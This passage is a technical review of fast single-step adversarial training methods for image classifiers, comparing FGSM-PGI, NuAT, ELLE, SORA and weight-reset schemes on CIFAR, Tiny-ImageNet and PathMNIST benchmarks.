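*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* took its idea from two-step PGD training, which didn't collapse in 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. Two-step PGD is FGSM from a start that an earlier gradient step has already made harmful. Its method, FGSM-PGI, gets such a start without the extra gradient by reusing old perturbations. They can come from the previous batch, from the same image in the previous epoch, or from a blend of everything that the image has received so far. For the blend, the algorithm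 stores a start η and a running total m of gradient signs for every image, and updates both once per epoch:

s = sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

m ← μm + s

δ = clip(η + αs, −ε, ε)

η ← clip(η + α·sign(m), −ε, ε)

The network trains on x + δ, and the new η is stored until the image is used again. The factor μ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. If a pixel's gradient has usually been positive, its starting value keeps moving in the positive direction after a single negative gradient. FGSM-PGI also penalizes the squared distance between the network's outputs at x + η and at x + δ.

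In the 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, the blend reached 49.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.94% for starts from the previous epoch and 47.47% for starts from the previous batch. It was the only version whose last epoch was as robust as its best. But storing perturbations for every image takes a lot of memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for plain FGSM.

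### Penalties on the network's outputs

Sriramanan and colleagues proposed NuAT in 2021. It trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for letting the attack change the network's raw scores, F:

L(θ, x, y) + λ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖∗

For a batch of 128 images and ten classes, the change in the network's outputs, F(x + δ) − F(x), is a table with 128 rows and ten columns. The table's nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how much of the change lies along each of several perpendicular directions.

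A batch of two images and two classes is enough to see what this does. If the attack raises the first class's score by 1 on both images, the rows are (1, 0) and (1, 0), and the nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41. If it raises a different class on each image, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the norm is 2. The squared changes add up to 2 in both cases, so the penalty is heavier when the attack affects different images in different ways. (Pan describes the penalty as acting against changes concentrated in a few directions, which has it backward.)

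ELLE, which Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, goes back to local linearity. It draws two random points x₁ and x₂ in the ball and a random point x₃ = (1 − a)x₁ + ax₂ on the line between them. The penalty is

[ L(θ, x₃, y) − (1 − a)·L(θ, x₁, y) − a·L(θ, x₂, y) ]²

This penalty is zero if the loss is linear between x₁ and x₂. ELLE compares losses, whereas GradAlign compares gradients, so ELLE avoids double backpropagation and takes about half as long. However, *SORA* reports that ELLE's penalty grew as large as 10²⁰ on wide networks, which caused a numerical overflow and ruined the training run.

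### Step sizes and overfitting to one ε

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues noticed that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. *SORA* (June 2026) calls this epsilon overfitting. One collapsed network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, classified 38.2% of images correctly under FGSM at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255 and 58.1% at 9/255. Its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at all three values. On this account, a step of fixed length trains the network to lower its loss only in the narrow region where the step lands. The results don't fit this account perfectly, since a network fitted only to its training ε should do best near 8/255, and this one did much better at 5/255 than at 9/255.

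The proposed remedy, also called SORA, estimates how far the attack can go before the loss starts to fall. Let g be the input gradient at the start of the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. The loss rises at a rate of ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the loss is quadratic along the way, its slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − r), where r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

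For example, if a step of 8 levels leaves half the original slope, r is 0.5 and the peak is 16 levels from the start. If the slope is equally steep but reversed, r is −1 and the peak is 4 levels from the start, so the attack overshot. If r is 1, the loss is linear along that direction and the attack should take the largest step allowed.

As in "free" training, the second gradient comes from the backward pass that updates the weights. This is too late for the current batch, so SORA keeps a running average of r and applies it to the next batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 of the pixel range, and caps the resulting step size, α*, at 2ε. After a random start, each color value moves by a random amount between zero and α*, and SORA does not clip the total change to the budget. At ε = 8/255, these settings reduce α* below 2ε only when the average of r falls below about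 0.68.

On CIFAR-10 that almost never happened, and α* stayed at its cap for nearly the whole run, so any gain from SORA there comes from its noise and random step lengths. The adaptive part mattered on PathMNIST, a set of small color images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Removing it cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step lengths lowered it by only 0.2 points. This supports adjusting the step to the curvature more than it supports the paper's emphasis on variety.

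Comparing the same two gradients takes little compute and can warn of collapse. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the cosine between g and g′ began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Monitoring the cosine during training could replace repeated PGD checks.

### Resetting the weights

Pan (November 2026) leaves the collapse to happen and then undoes it. After every update, training adjusts a running average of the weights:

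w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

This average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs, so a collapse in the current weights affects it slowly. After each epoch, Pan measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below the best value so far, the averaged weights replace the current ones and training continues. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and a run may have no more than five resets.

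The threshold is based on the accuracy drops observed during training. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below, which leaves little room for error. In one run, a threshold of 8 points ended with an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10, the same run reset one epoch later, from an average that the collapse had already damaged, and ended at 7.94%.

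The reset needs averaged weights that stay robust, and under plain FGSM training they don't. Adding the reset to plain FGSM training gave 38.34%, about the same as keeping the averaged weights from a good epoch. With no limit on resets, such a run triggered 68 in 100 epochs.

Pan therefore used a different base method, which trains on clean images with two penalties on how much an attack changes the scores. One is a nuclear norm like NuAT's, and the other is a squared distance for each image. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended below 8% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, all four ended between 50.19% and 50.61%.

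The reset prevented a collapse in only one of those four runs. The other three never triggered it, including one that had collapsed when trained without resets. Small changes to the code can alter which runs collapse, so that run may have avoided collapse by luck. The version without resets had also failed in a way that a reset wouldn't have caught, because its accuracy on the held-out images was still 59% when its accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD fell to 26%. By Pan's calculation, four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

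### A comparison under the same conditions

Most of these methods were first tested with different networks, schedules and training lengths, so the original results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao avoided this problem in the FastAT Benchmark by training 18-layer networks with every method in one codebase, for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255 with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy, and the training time on CIFAR-10.

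| Training | CIFAR-10 | Time (seconds) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
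| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

FGSM-PGI and LIET, which tries to remove label information from the perturbation, did well on all three datasets. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds to train on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 28,575 for PGD training, and was barely more robust than plain PGD.

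NuAT had the best single-step result on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain FGSM on the other two datasets. The weight of its penalty is probably part of the reason. Pan found that a nuclear-norm weight of 4, which worked on CIFAR-10, reduced his own method to 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet, and that a weight near 1 fixed the problem. *SORA* used a weight of 1 for NuAT on datasets with many classes and got 22.13% on CIFAR-100, slightly ahead of N-FGSM in the same tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, NuAT was still far behind.

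### Has single-step training caught up?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training in much less time. LIET scores more than five points higher than plain PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their conclusion understates the advantage in that comparison.

But that row is the wrong comparison, because the single-step methods presumably had the advantage of weight averaging and plain PGD did not. The benchmark's stated protocol applies weight averaging to every method, yet the table lists PGD both with and without it. The memory figures are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training peaked at 1.30 GB, while plain FGSM and averaged PGD both peaked at 1.39 GB, as one would expect if every method except plain PGD kept a second copy of the weights.

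Averaged PGD beats every single-step method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only by 0.4 points over NuAT on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 over LIET on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is 0.1 points ahead, which is within the noise. The best single-step methods therefore come very close to averaged PGD on these networks in about 40% of the time, a large improvement over plain FGSM training, which used to end at zero.

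The close results all come from methods with a penalty on the network's outputs, which the PGD row doesn't have. N-FGSM changes only the attack, and it is 2.7 points behind averaged PGD on CIFAR-10. In separate tests in *SORA*, it was 2.2 points behind ten-step PGD. Using a single step probably still loses two or three points, which the penalties make up for. A multi-step method with the same penalties might again outperform the single-step methods, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

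The scores also don't show collapses. Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that does best under ten-step PGD, so plain FGSM has 37.28% in the table instead of zero. The table therefore measures each method's peak robustness, and a user who trains to the end without this check may do much worse. Running the check on 1,000 images after each epoch adds only about a tenth to the gradient computations of a single-step epoch. Pan counted 11 collapses among about 60 CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's published training curves.

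Selecting a network by its accuracy under PGD can also lead to the wrong choice. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46 ± 25.27% is consistent with two runs near 47% and a third near 3%. If the spread in ELLE's other scores comes from the same bad run, that network still had about 47% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 37% under 50-step PGD, so the selection procedure would probably not have rejected it. The method of Kim and colleagues, which trains on the first misclassified point along the FGSM direction, has a similar gap between attacks without the large spread across runs. Its accuracy is 51.46% under 50-step PGD and 38.33% under AutoAttack.

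Pan tested his reset method under the benchmark's protocol and compared the results with the benchmark's published scores. The method scored 50.45 ± 0.20% on CIFAR-10, practically level with averaged PGD. It scored 27.15 ± 0.04% on CIFAR-100, against 26.90% for averaged PGD, and 20.47 ± 0.11% on Tiny-ImageNet, against 19.77%. A run took 1.05 hours on CIFAR, compared with about two hours for PGD.

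These are the best single-step results in this comparison, but they reveal little about the effect of resets, because none occurred in the reported CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs. The gains came from the penalties, whose weights Pan chose separately for each dataset after trying a range of settings and scoring them under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, one of the earlier settings averaged 26.10%. There was no such search for averaged PGD, so a lead of 0.25 points, from four runs against three, isn't enough to say that single-step training has overtaken it. The Tiny-ImageNet lead of 0.7 points is stronger evidence, though it rests on three runs.

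### Larger budgets, wider networks and other images

The benchmark covers one budget and two nearly identical networks. In *SORA*'s tests on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, N-FGSM had 29.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD and SORA had 27.1%, but SORA had higher clean accuracy (67.7% against 61.2%). A method that works at one budget can fail at a larger one. The robust accuracy of MultiGrad, which changes only the pixels where the gradients from three random starts agree in sign, fell from 36.7% at 12/255 to 0.0% at 16/255.

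Those tests did not include multi-step training at the larger budgets or any AutoAttack scores. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at 16/255, single-step training with GradAlign was more than four points behind ten-step training. The later comparisons do not show that this gap has closed.

Several of the repairs work less well on wider networks. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, averaged over three seeds, as reported in *SORA*. The wide network has 28 layers, each ten times as wide as usual.

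| Training | CIFAR-10, 18 layers | CIFAR-10, wide | PathMNIST, 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 42.48% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| NuAT | 45.90% | 7.13% | 10.43% |
| ELLE | 40.63% | 16.89% | 34.60% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 45.26% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 44.96% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.30% | 42.69% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.15% | 47.17% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and SORA both did better on the wider network but stayed about two points behind ten-step PGD. NuAT, the strongest single-step method on the smaller network, lost nearly all its robustness on the wider one. On Tiny-ImageNet with the wide network, N-FGSM reached 16.58% and SORA 14.31%, although the paper describes SORA as the only fast method that consistently matches or beats the best.

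On PathMNIST, ten-step PGD was 15 points ahead of the best single-step method. Two-step PGD was five points ahead of SORA with nearly the same clean accuracy, but it computes three gradients per batch instead of SORA's two. For images like these, one extra gradient may be a better use of computing time than any of the repairs.

*SORA* also reports results for a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.91% after plain FGSM training, close to the 22.21% after two-step PGD training. But the transformer was a poor classifier, with 38% clean accuracy after FGSM training. On PathMNIST, the FGSM-trained version had only 8.02%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with full-size images, SORA had 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%, from one run each and with no multi-step result for comparison.

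Some of the failures on PathMNIST may come from settings that suited CIFAR-10. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. GradAlign did not exceed 9% on PathMNIST with any of five penalty weights. SORA used the same constants on every dataset, but two of them were chosen on PathMNIST, where raising the constant in the step-size formula from 0.02 to 0.05 cut accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 19.9%. Searching for better settings also takes time, and a single-step method that needs three or four trial runs on each new dataset takes as long as one run of PGD training.
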